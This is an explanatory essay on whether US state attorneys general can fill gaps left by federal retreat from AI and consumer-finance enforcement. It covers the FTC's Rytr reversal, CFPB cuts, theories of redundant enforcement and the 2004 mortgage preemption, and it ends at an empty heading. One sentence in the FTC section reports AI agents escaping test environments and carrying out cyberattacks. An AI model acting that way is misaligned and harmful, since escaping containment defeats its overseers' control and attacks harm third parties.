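# Can state attorneys general make up for federal withdrawal from AI oversight?

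## Who can enforce rules on AI in the United States, and what federal agencies have stopped doing

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state, elected by voters in most states. AGs defend the state in court and advise its agencies. They can also investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf, which is how they have become involved in artificial intelligence. The United States has no comprehensive AI statute and no AI regulator. A few states have passed AI laws, but companies that build or use AI are mostly subject to older laws on deception, credit, competition and discrimination. Federal agencies enforce some of those laws and states enforce others, and their authority often overlaps.

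Federal agencies have partially withdrawn since January 2025, dropping, narrowing or not bringing enforcement that they have the power to bring. State AGs have brought many of the cases that followed. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) quotes California's AG, Rob Bonta, as saying, "if they're not going to do it, we'll do it." Whether the states can do so depends partly on the tools they have and partly on how much the federal agencies have given up. The federal withdrawal is easy to overstate, since federal investigators were demanding testimony from the executives of a leading AI company in October 2026.

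### The federal enforcers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing the United States has to a general consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bars unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

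The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 unless the conduct also breaks a specific FTC rule. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later breaks that order. Old orders therefore remain useful to the agency.

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis. The bureau writes and enforces rules for lenders, and supervises the larger ones by sending in examiners. Its authority extends to AI used in credit scoring and loan approval. The Justice Department brings antitrust and civil rights cases, and sues companies that defraud government programmes. Other agencies also enforce rules on AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pursues public companies that exaggerate their use of AI to investors.

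### How an attorney general builds a case

A case often starts with complaints from customers, parents or former employees. If the complaints suggest a pattern, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels the recipient to provide documents or testimony before any lawsuit. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that defends companies in these investigations, considers the state powers similar to those of federal agencies and warns clients to expect very broad requests. For an AI company, the demand can matter as much as the lawsuit because it can give the attorney general internal test results and staff messages about known risks.

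An attorney general's suit usually rests on a UDAP law, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) lists features of these laws that defendants dislike: they often allow a penalty for each violation, the state does not have to prove what any individual lost, and defendants often struggle to move the case to federal court. The conduct these laws cover varies by state. New York's covered only deceptive conduct until February 2026, when the FAIR Act allowed the attorney general to sue over unfair and abusive conduct as well.

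Section 17206 of California's Business and Professions Code sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, so the maximum total depends largely on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company runs four advertisements that falsely describe its chatbot as safe for children, and 40,000 Californians subscribe after seeing them. The maximum is $10,000 (4 × $2,500) if the court counts advertisements and $100 million (40,000 × $2,500) if it counts subscribers. The statute leaves the method of counting to the courts. It also requires the judge to consider the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can pay, so actual penalties are often below the maximum. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302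 million in penalties at $1,250 a violation, or roughly 240,000 violations.

An AG can seek money and also an injunction, a court order to stop or change a practice. For an AI product, that might mean adding an age check, changing a default setting or removing a feature. Most companies prefer to settle, and a settlement can include similar terms without a trial. Settlement amounts vary widely. Cleary Gottlieb lists a $530,000 privacy settlement between California and Sling TV in 2025, and a $200 million one between New York and a large cryptocurrency firm the same year. California's privacy settlements have typically also required substantial changes to products or marketing, which can hurt a company with a single main product more than the payment does.

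Congress has also authorized AGs to enforce some federal statutes. They can sue under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which bars unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. They can also enforce HIPAA's health privacy rules and bring antitrust claims under the Clayton Act on behalf of their residents. Under the children's privacy and consumer finance statutes, the AG has to notify the federal agency, which may then join the case.

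Only the FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, so an AG who wants to challenge the same conduct has to use state law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, does not give AGs a right to sue either, but in 2022 the CFPB took the position that they could sue over ECOA violations under the Consumer Financial Protection Act. The bureau withdrew that interpretation in May 2025, under new leadership. The withdrawal does not change the statute, but an AG who sues on this basis now has to persuade a judge without the bureau's support.

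### The Rytr order

The best-documented example of a federal agency giving up an AI case it had already won is the FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. One of Rytr's features drafted customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC, then under chair Lina Khan, accused the company of breaking section 5. The case was one of five in a sweep called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

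The FTC had two theories against Rytr. The first, "means and instrumentalities", holds a company liable for giving others the means to deceive the public. The second was that it was unfair to sell a service that could generate reviews in bulk without regard for their accuracy. Rytr settled, and the final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

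Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented as a commissioner, became chairman the next month. On 22 December 2025, the date in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, Ferguson and one other commissioner cancelled the order by two votes to none, with Rytr's consent. Their reasoning is in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. They identified three situations in which courts or the agency had accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory:

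- the supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself
- the product is inherently deceptive
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law

They found that the 2024 complaint fit none of them. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

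The legal argument is reasonable. The complaint was weak because it alleged harm from fake reviews without identifying any, and the commissioners were entitled to think that a drafting tool has honest uses. But they also gave a policy reason. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy identifies the Rytr decision as the agency's first action under that instruction.

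The FTC has given up early cases against general-purpose tools, where nobody can yet point to a victim. Baker Botts' *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* goes further and describes the change as a shift from potential harm to actual harm as the threshold for an AI case. That is probably a little too strong. The commissioners left the third situation open, so a company that knows its customers are using its tool to deceive people could still face a case, and the unfairness test still covers practices that are only *likely* to injure. The loss of early cases may be small for fake reviews, but it would be larger for AI products whose first serious failure could do a great deal of damage.

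No state can revive the Rytr order, because no state can enforce section 5. An AG could try the same theory under a state UDAP law, but the FTC's reversal may weaken the case in state court. Under Massachusetts's consumer protection act, for example, courts take guidance from how the FTC and federal courts interpret section 5.

### The end of federal disparate-impact enforcement

The federal retreat on discrimination is much broader. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group much more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that. This matters for AI because a lending model may not be given an applicant's race but still rely on facts that track it closely, such as neighbourhood or shopping habits. An investigator looking only for intent may find nothing, but comparing the model's results across groups would reveal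 the problem.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the doctrine. The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that this kind of liability pushes institutions into race-conscious policies to even out results. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order presses agencies not only to drop cases but also to ask courts to lift injunctions the agencies have already won.

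The CFPB then wrote the policy into its rules. It proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and published the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already cut the doctrine from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations. Before the rule took effect, the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls the change a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of practice.

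Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they remain liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The new rule could also still be struck down. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the CFPB over the rule in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. For now, though, if an algorithm turns a borrower down for a car loan or a credit card, no federal agency will examine the pattern of its decisions for unintended discrimination. This is the clearest gap that federal withdrawal has left for the states.

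### Staff and money

The CFPB has shrunk drastically, the FTC only somewhat. The CFPB numbers below come from Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2026) and Orrick (2026). The FTC numbers come from the agency's own staffing history and Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*.

| | Earlier | Latest | Planned or funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB, all staff | 1,723 (fiscal 2025, authorised) | 1,174 (April 2026) | 556 |
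| CFPB, enforcement | 254 (fiscal 2025, authorised) | 137 (April 2026) | 50 |
| FTC, all staff | 1,292 (fiscal 2024) | 1,225 (fiscal 2025) | 1,100 (fiscal 2026) |

The CFPB's starting figures are authorised posts, some of which may have been empty, so the real fall to April 2026 could be smaller than it looks. The plan would still cut supervision sharply, from 350 people to 77. According to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Gives Court New Plan to Fire Half of Remaining Staff* (2026), this plan replaces an earlier one that would have removed up to 90% of the staff. The bureau partly blames Congress, since a July 2025 law cut its annual funding cap by nearly half. It also told the court that the investigations its leadership had approved did not need so many lawyers. One employee told Government Executive (2026) that many functions the law requires would apparently have no staff left.

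Courts have blocked or delayed some of these cuts. A March 2025 injunction blocked the mass layoffs, and in June 2026 the appeals court sent the revised plan back to the district judge to decide whether the injunction should stand (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *D.C. Circuit Remands NTEU v. CFPB to District Court*, 2026). In September another judge held that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful, following two similar rulings (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). The bureau will probably survive in some form, but 50 enforcement lawyers and support staff covering the whole country's consumer finance industry would have little time for slow, technical cases about credit algorithms.

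The FTC's staff fell by about 5% between fiscal 2024 and 2025 but stayed above its 2023 level. Its appropriation then dropped by a tenth, from $425.7 million to $383.6 million. If staffing falls to 1,100, the agency will be roughly the size it was in 2019, before generative AI was a consumer product. For fiscal 2027, it has requested funding to bring staffing back up to 1,183. The cuts cannot explain why the FTC chose to cancel the Rytr order, because it had enough staff to keep the order in place.

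### What the federal agencies have kept up

On the day it released Rytr, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about fake reviews, under a rule that carries penalties. It also cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", as an example of the work it would continue. Cases about false claims for AI products are the most consistent part of federal enforcement, and appointees of both parties have been willing to bring them. Morgan Lewis adds that the Justice Department has signalled interest in fraud cases over AI tools in government-funded health care, and that the department and the FTC have both taken positions in lawsuits over pricing algorithms.

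The FTC has also been active on children and chatbots. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The agency asked how they make money from engagement, how they approve characters, what harms they look for before and after release, and what they do with users' conversations. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Such a study can inform later cases, but it cannot itself end in an order or a fine. No report from this one appears to have come out by early December 2026.

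The 2026 investigation is more serious. CBS News reports in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating AI companies since that summer over possible risks to consumers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

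On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies. Earlier that month the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that Ferguson co-chairs, had announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. Demands for testimony from Anthropic's executives followed on 26 October.

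The FTC still seems to be active on AI, but these actions raise a worry about how it picks its targets. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the October demands appeared to confirm this. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI received the same kind of document request and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also been told to testify. The FTC has also worked on matters closer to the administration's politics. In July 2026, it asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI chatbots' answers (PYMNTS, 2026, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*).

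### The case for one light national standard

The administration defends this withdrawal by arguing that the country is in a race for AI leadership, that existing law already covers people who use AI to cheat, and that rules against merely possible harms will burden honest developers first. Ferguson warned in the Rytr dissent against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". On this view, state rules make the problem worse because developers offer much the same model nationwide, so the strictest state can end up setting the terms for residents of the other forty-nine. The executive order of 11 December 2025 therefore called for a national policy framework and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

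People outside the government make this argument too. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose fears that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance and still fail to protect children, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

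The patchwork argument is strongest against new state statutes with conflicting technical requirements. It is weaker against an AG who sues over a false safety claim, since companies that sell nationally have been subject to fifty state laws on unfair and deceptive practices for decades and can mostly comply with all of them by telling the truth. The argument is somewhat stronger when an AG alleges unfairness, because that standard is vague and fifty-odd officials, most of them elected, may interpret it differently.

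The larger difficulty is that the national standard does not exist yet. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and an executive order alone cannot preempt, or override, state law. Preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. If Congress blocked the states' AI laws without replacing them, most consumers would be left with section 5 and the FTC's current view of when to use it.

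## When a second enforcer adds protection

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that it can be a mistake to abolish one of two agencies doing the same job, as governments often do to save money. The article opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the plane. Equipment that looks superfluous on a normal flight makes a plane reliable, and Landau thought overlapping agencies could do the same for a government. Redundancy, in this sense, is overlap that lets one enforcer catch what another misses.

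Landau took one of his arguments from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that enough unreliable parts can form a reliable system. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the passage, in which the chance of failure falls exponentially as parts are added. If each enforcer misses a random half of all violations, two enforcers together miss a quarter and three miss an eighth.

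Landau also argued that overlap exposes mistakes. An organisation cut down to its "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, according to a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The same applies in law enforcement. If only the FTC could police AI marketing and it wrongly decided that a practice was harmless, no judge would hear the case, whereas a state lawsuit would make somebody else look at the facts.

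### How much a second enforcer adds

Suppose a federal agency acts on a given violation with probability f and the states act on it with probability s. If they decide independently, the violation escapes both with probability (1 − f)(1 − s), so at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − f)(1 − s). Nobody knows the true values for AI, so the numbers below are invented.

| | f | s | Chance that both fail together | Violations acted on |
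|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both enforcers active | 0.4 | 0.3 | none | 58% |
| Federal agency withdraws | 0.1 | 0.3 | none | 37% |
| States make up the loss | 0.1 | 0.53 | none | 58% |
| Both active, with a shared weakness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20% | 46% |

If the federal agency acts on 40% of violations and the states independently act on 30%, 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of violations escape both. If the federal share falls to 10%, 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% escape. To get back to 42%, the states need to act on a share s such that 0.9 × (1 − s) = 0.42. That share is about 53%, or nearly 80% more violations than before. The states' rise of 23 percentage points is smaller than the federal fall of 30 because the states would have caught some of the abandoned cases anyway.

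In the last row, a shared weakness disables both enforcers for 20% of violations, so the formula applies only to the other 80% (0.8 × 0.58 ≈ 46%). Adding more enforcers with the same weakness could never raise the total above 80%.

### Why enforcers fail together

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this problem after the attacks of September 11, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards around American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three ways in which extra guards could make a site less secure:

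- the additions can create a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats every layer at once (Sagan's term is "common-mode error")
- each guard may slack off in the belief that another one is watching
- managers may take bigger risks because they feel protected

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three, including common-mode error. A simulation of guards is thin evidence about lawyers, but state and federal enforcers do share some weaknesses. Both learn of most harms from complaints, news reports and documents that the company hands over, so both could miss a dangerous flaw in a model that has not yet hurt anyone. They also share legal theories, so a federal retreat like the one in Rytr can weaken state claims too.

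*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) examines how agencies can slack off when they share a task. Earlier work had treated each agency's effort as fixed. In Ting's game-theoretic model, a political leader decides how many agencies get a task, and each agency, which may not share the leader's aims, decides how hard to work on it. When either agency could do the job, each has a reason to leave the hard part to the other, and two agencies can do worse than one. For example, suppose an agency working alone would act on half of all violations. If it gets a partner and each then acts on only 25%, the pair catches 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%. The pair would catch more than the single agency if each acted on more than about 29%.

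An open federal withdrawal should reduce this problem between federal and state enforcers. An AG can leave a case to the CFPB only while the CFPB might bring it, and the CFPB will no longer bring disparate-impact cases. If AGs step in when federal agencies pull back, as California's has promised to, s rises when f falls, and the states do better than in the second row of the table. A quiet withdrawal is more dangerous, because an agency that keeps an investigation open for years without doing much gives every AG an excuse to wait.

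AGs also free-ride on one another. *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (Dishman 2020) describes the typical multistate action, in which several AGs investigate, sue or settle together, as a pyramid. A few offices do the early investigation, file the first suits and negotiate. Some of the others only sign the finished settlement, which entitles their state to a share of the money. New York has led these actions about twice as often as the next most active state. Pooling lets states take on a company that none of them could afford to sue alone. But because some offices rely on others to start cases, fifty AGs provide fewer than fifty independent chances of catching a violation. If each office independently had a 5% chance of opening a case over any given violation, fifty offices would together catch 92% of violations, but only 40% if just ten of them ever started cases.

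Dishman also argues that enforcers of every kind pursue the same large companies, because those companies can pay and attract publicity. This undermines the simple formula more than free-riding does. Suppose half of all violations are conspicuous, and the federal agency acts on 70% of those and the states on 55%. For the obscure half, the figures are 10% and 5%. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the total acted on drops from 58% to just over 50%, and more than 85% of the obscure violations draw no action. In AI, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be in the conspicuous half, while a scoring tool licensed by a few hundred landlords would probably be in the obscure half.

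### The legal scholars' disagreement

Congress lets both a federal agency and the states enforce many federal statutes. Lemos (2011), in *State Enforcement of Federal Law*, argues that this gives states a distinct kind of power, because they can increase enforcement and press their own reading of a federal law even where federal law has displaced state law. AGs also differ from the heads of federal agencies. They are generalists, voters in 43 states elect them, and most are independent of the governor and the legislature. An industry that has won over a federal regulator therefore still has to deal with AGs, although Dishman notes that lobbyists have begun to court them too.

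*Dissenting by Enforcing* (Lehner, 2018) applies similar reasoning to a president who stops enforcing a law. It proposes that AGs respond by enforcing their states' consumer protection statutes, as they already must where only the FTC can enforce the federal law.

*Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (Clopton, 2016) offers the most careful defence of overlap. It concerns government agencies and private plaintiffs, but its reasoning applies fairly well to federal and state enforcers. A second enforcer can correct errors, add resources, bring in information and keep watch on a first enforcer who is serving somebody else's interests. Clopton adds that the enforcers must be diverse. This partly answers Sagan, because enforcers with different sources, skills and political masters are less likely to fail together. AGs meet the condition in some respects. A local office may hear from a family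 harmed by a chatbot long before federal agencies do, but AGs are less likely to supply technical knowledge that those agencies lack.

*Diagonal Public Enforcement* (Clopton 2018) adds that outside enforcers can prod inactive institutions to act, and weighs this benefit against the risks of excessive and incoherent enforcement. Amanda Rose is mainly concerned with those risks.

Rose (2010), in *The multienforcer approach to securities fraud deterrence*, observed that punishing fraud can cause over-deterrence, in which companies that fear penalties for honest mistakes give up useful activity or spend too much on legal caution. She argued that a single federal enforcer would be best if federal officials simply pursued the public interest. Otherwise, she argued, extra enforcers are worth having only if a federal agency with sole authority would consistently do too little, the extra enforcement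 would save more than it costs, and no reform of the agency would do better still. Rose doubted that all three conditions held for securities fraud and favoured exclusive federal authority over national cases, together with reforms to the agency's incentives. She noted with some alarm that the Obama administration wanted to copy shared enforcement in consumer finance. Congress did so later that year, which is why AGs can now sue under the Consumer Financial Protection Act.

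The over-deterrence argument has a plausible mechanism. A state that wins a large penalty from an out-of-state company keeps the money, while shareholders, employees and customers elsewhere bear most of the cost. Restraint by one enforcer also achieves little if another goes ahead. Dishman's example is Deutsche Bank, which manipulated a benchmark interest rate. In 2015 the bank agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to US federal agencies, New York's financial regulator and a British regulator. It then settled with 45 AGs for $220 million in 2017 and with private plaintiffs for $240 million in 2018. The AGs' share was only about 7% of the total, and the total alone doesn't show whether the punishment was excessive. Still, the prospect of further claims can make a company fight harder and settle later. Clopton sensibly suggests subtracting what a company has already paid from later damages, while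 still allowing a second enforcer to challenge a weak settlement.

Federal withdrawal weakens this objection because states have less federal enforcement to duplicate. The objection still partly applies, because private class actions continue and dozens of AGs can still pursue the same AI company.

Rose's other objection, in *State Enforcement of National Policy* (2013), is that shared enforcement can distort federal policy and blur who is responsible for it. Rose accepts that states can make up for an agency that has become too close to the industry it regulates, so the value of shared enforcement depends on the field. Testing Rose's first condition requires deciding how much enforcement is right. For example, the CFPB's critics see its change on disparate impact as a failure to enforce the law, while the administration sees it as the correct policy, chosen by an elected president.

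The Rytr order supports Rose's objection. The commissioners gave reasons for cancelling it, so an AG who revived the same theory would be contesting a considered national decision. The objection is weaker in fair lending, because federal agencies have given up disparate impact but Congress has not told the states to do the same. An AG who applies a state discrimination law is enforcing what that state's legislature passed.

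The federal government also often has no single policy to protect. *State Enforcement in a Polycentric World* (Hyman and Kovacic, 2020) recounts how the FTC won an antitrust ruling against the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2019, after which the Justice Department urged the appeals court to throw it out. Adding fifty states could still make policy less consistent, although *Dr. Spitzlove* (Mathiesen, 2006) found that New York's aggressive cases of the early 2000s had not led to the feared fragmentation of securities regulation.

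Accountability is harder to settle. Lemos and Young (2018), in *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, concede that some state litigation deepens political division but think that AGs compare well with class action lawyers because states have democratic checks. Those checks work only within each state, so a Texan who dislikes what California's AG has done to a chatbot cannot vote against him.

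### Judging a backstop

A backstop is an enforcer that acts when the first one does not. The formula overstates a backstop's value because it counts a violation as dealt with once anyone acts on it. A suit that ends in a small payment after six years scores the same as an order that fixes a product within a month. Five questions help distinguish such cases.

1. **Did the states act?** This is the s in the formula. A case that depended on federal investigators or federal files is weak evidence of what states can do alone.

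2. **How fast did they act?** The useful measure is the time from the first public evidence of harm to the first binding restriction. An AI company may have replaced the product several times by then.

3. **Did the company change its conduct?** A large company can treat a payment as a cost of doing business. A required change to the product is worth more, especially if someone checks that it happened.

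4. **Did the result reach the whole country?** An AG sues for the residents of one state. Some companies then change the product everywhere because separate versions are expensive, but others change it only where they must.

5. **Could someone undo it?** The Rytr order lasted about a year before two commissioners cancelled it. A state result can fall on appeal, expire, or lose the support of a newly elected AG. When many AGs hold separate judgments, no single election can wipe them all out, but one act of Congress preempting the state laws behind them might.

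## How states and federal regulators clashed over predatory mortgage lending

Federal preemption has undercut state consumer protection before, in the mortgage market of the early 2000s. Lenders were selling more subprime mortgages, home loans with higher interest rates for people with weak credit. Some of these loans were predatory, meaning that the lender disguised the terms, charged excessive fees or lent more than the borrower could repay. States passed laws against such loans and sued some of the largest lenders, but the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from the state laws. Because only some states had strict laws and only some lenders were exempt, economists could later compare the groups, which makes this the most closely studied case of states acting while a federal regulator held back.

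### State laws and the first settlements

Congress acted first, with the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, which restricted mortgages with very high interest rates or fees. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) notes that lenders made virtually no loans above the act's thresholds in the years before the crash. North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by the end of 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had laws modelled on the federal act. Eight of those states had merely copied the federal act's coverage, in several cases to override stricter city ordinances.

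The stronger state laws covered more loans and restricted the terms and practices most likely to ruin a borrower. They limited prepayment penalties, which are charges for paying a loan off early and can trap people in a bad mortgage, and balloon payments, which are large sums due at the end of a loan. They also restricted lending without checking that the borrower could repay.

AGs also pursued individual lenders. On 11 October 2002, Household Finance agreed to pay up to $484 million to consumers nationwide. The Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Baker Announces Nationwide Predatory Lending Settlement With Household Finance* (2002) called this the largest restitution ever in a state or federal consumer case. The AGs alleged that Household had misrepresented loan terms and withheld important information. According to the Washington Attorney General, the settlement also required Household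 to ensure that a new loan benefited the borrower, usually through lower payments or a lower interest rate. Inman News' *Predatory pay-up kicks in* (2002) reported that the agreement took effect on 20 December, by which time courts in 41 jurisdictions had entered consent decrees. It eventually included all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

The payments were small compared with the loans. The State of Maine counted 2,194 residents who had borrowed about $137 million from Household's subsidiaries since 1999. Their restitution came to $1.64 million, which was about $750 each, or 1.2% of what they had borrowed.

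Ameriquest settled with 49 states and the District of Columbia on 23 January 2006. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $325 million, with $295 million for borrowers and $30 million for the states. The Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces Settlement with Ameriquest* (2006) put the number of loans at 725,037, which makes the restitution about $407 a loan. The conduct terms were stronger than the financial terms. Ameriquest had to use independent loan closers and stop soliciting most borrowers to refinance in the first 24 months of a loan. According to the Alaska Department of Law, an independent monitor with access to the company's documents and staff would report to the attorneys general for five years.

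These settlements probably did little to change the wider market before 2008. The Ameriquest settlement covers loans from as late as December 2005, so the alleged abuses went on for three years after Household's record payment. Ameriquest and its affiliate Argent still made about $70 billion of subprime loans in 2005, more than any other lender, according to National Mortgage News' *Ameriquest Settles With 49 States* (2006). The $325 million settlement was less than half a percent of that year's lending. The investigation and negotiations took about two years, according to the State of Maine's *State, 1,000+ Maine Consumers To Get Over $1 Million From Ameriquest Settlement*, and the subprime market began to collapse within a year of the deal.

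A settlement also binds only the company that signs it, so competitors could keep selling the same loans until an AG pursued them too. State lending laws were more promising because they applied to every lender at once. That changed when the federal regulator intervened.

### The 2004 exemption

In 1996 another federal regulator exempted federally chartered savings institutions from state credit laws, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) later did much the same for national banks. In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's lending law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries, including the subprime lender First Franklin. It published a general rule on 13 January 2004, which took effect on 12 February. The OCC (2004) told bank executives that state laws would not apply if they "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's federally authorised powers.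 Its examples included laws that regulated loan terms or required a state licence.

A companion rule also barred states from "prosecuting enforcement actions" against national banks. So even when a state law still applied to a national bank, the state's AG could not enforce it.

The OCC still set its own national standard against predatory lending and prohibited its banks from using unfair and deceptive practices. The OCC's *Combating Abusive Lending* described the standard as preventive because there was "scant evidence" of predatory practices among national banks. That claim has some support, as Ding and colleagues found that national banks' loans defaulted less often than those of independent mortgage companies in every product and period they examined.

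But the exemption also covered the banks' subsidiaries, and it gave other lenders a reason to become national banks or sell themselves to one. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both switched to national charters after the rule. In states with strict lending laws, the share of high-cost loans that came from exempt lenders, including savings institutions, rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. The federal regulator was also reducing what the states could catch, which is a serious problem for the simple model of redundancy.

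### How much damage the exemption did

Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million nonprime mortgages that lenders issued between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They mainly compared national banks' loans in states with strict laws to national banks' loans elsewhere, before and after the rule. They adjusted for credit scores, house prices and local unemployment, among other things. They used loans from independent mortgage companies, which had to obey state law throughout, to estimate how much the market was worsening regardless of the rule.

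The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinance loans, which replace a borrower's existing mortgage. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35% lower in the strict states than in the others. Afterwards they were only 14% lower, so the relative odds rose by about 32% (0.86 ÷ 0.653 ≈ 1.32). Part of that rise also occurred at the independent companies, and dividing it out leaves a 20% increase, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the exemption.

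The same calculation gave an increase of about 1% for adjustable-rate refinance loans from 2004 and none for those from 2005–2006. Home purchase loans showed no general increase either, perhaps because many state laws were weaker for these loans, so the banks had less to be exempted from.

The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), reports its most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the earlier draft had found almost nothing. It describes its findings as initial evidence that preemption "may" raise default risk. Both versions find harm in refinancing, but the 20% figure should not be taken as a precise estimate. The 2010 sample also left out loans that had failed or been paid off before December 2006, so it included only those older loans that had lasted until then.

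*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) compared the terms of loans made in the same county and month, so that differences in local demand would not distort the result. After the exemption, national banks were about 14% more likely than other lenders to attach a prepayment penalty. Roughly 30% of all loans in the sample had one. The average credit score of national banks' borrowers also fell by 40 points.

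More surprisingly, lenders that were not exempt from state law also began to make riskier loans where national banks had a large share of the local market. They could not copy the features that state law restricted, so they turned to others that it allowed. They became 7% more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4–5% more likely to make interest-only loans or loans that deferred repayment of the principal. This did not happen in counties where national banks had a small share. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), kept this finding and added that these lenders used low introductory rates to attract borrowers. Preemption can therefore weaken protection even at companies that it does not exempt, and proposals to preempt state AI laws carry the same risk.

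Ding and colleagues used independent companies to estimate what would have happened without the exemption. If competition from exempt banks made those companies' loans riskier too, the comparison understates the damage.

In their 2015 draft, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that the direct effect of exempting national banks from state lending laws accounted for about 10% of the increase in predatory loan features. The laws seem to have worked to some extent, and the exemption made things worse, but full state enforcement would not have prevented the crash.

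### What the courts and Congress gave back

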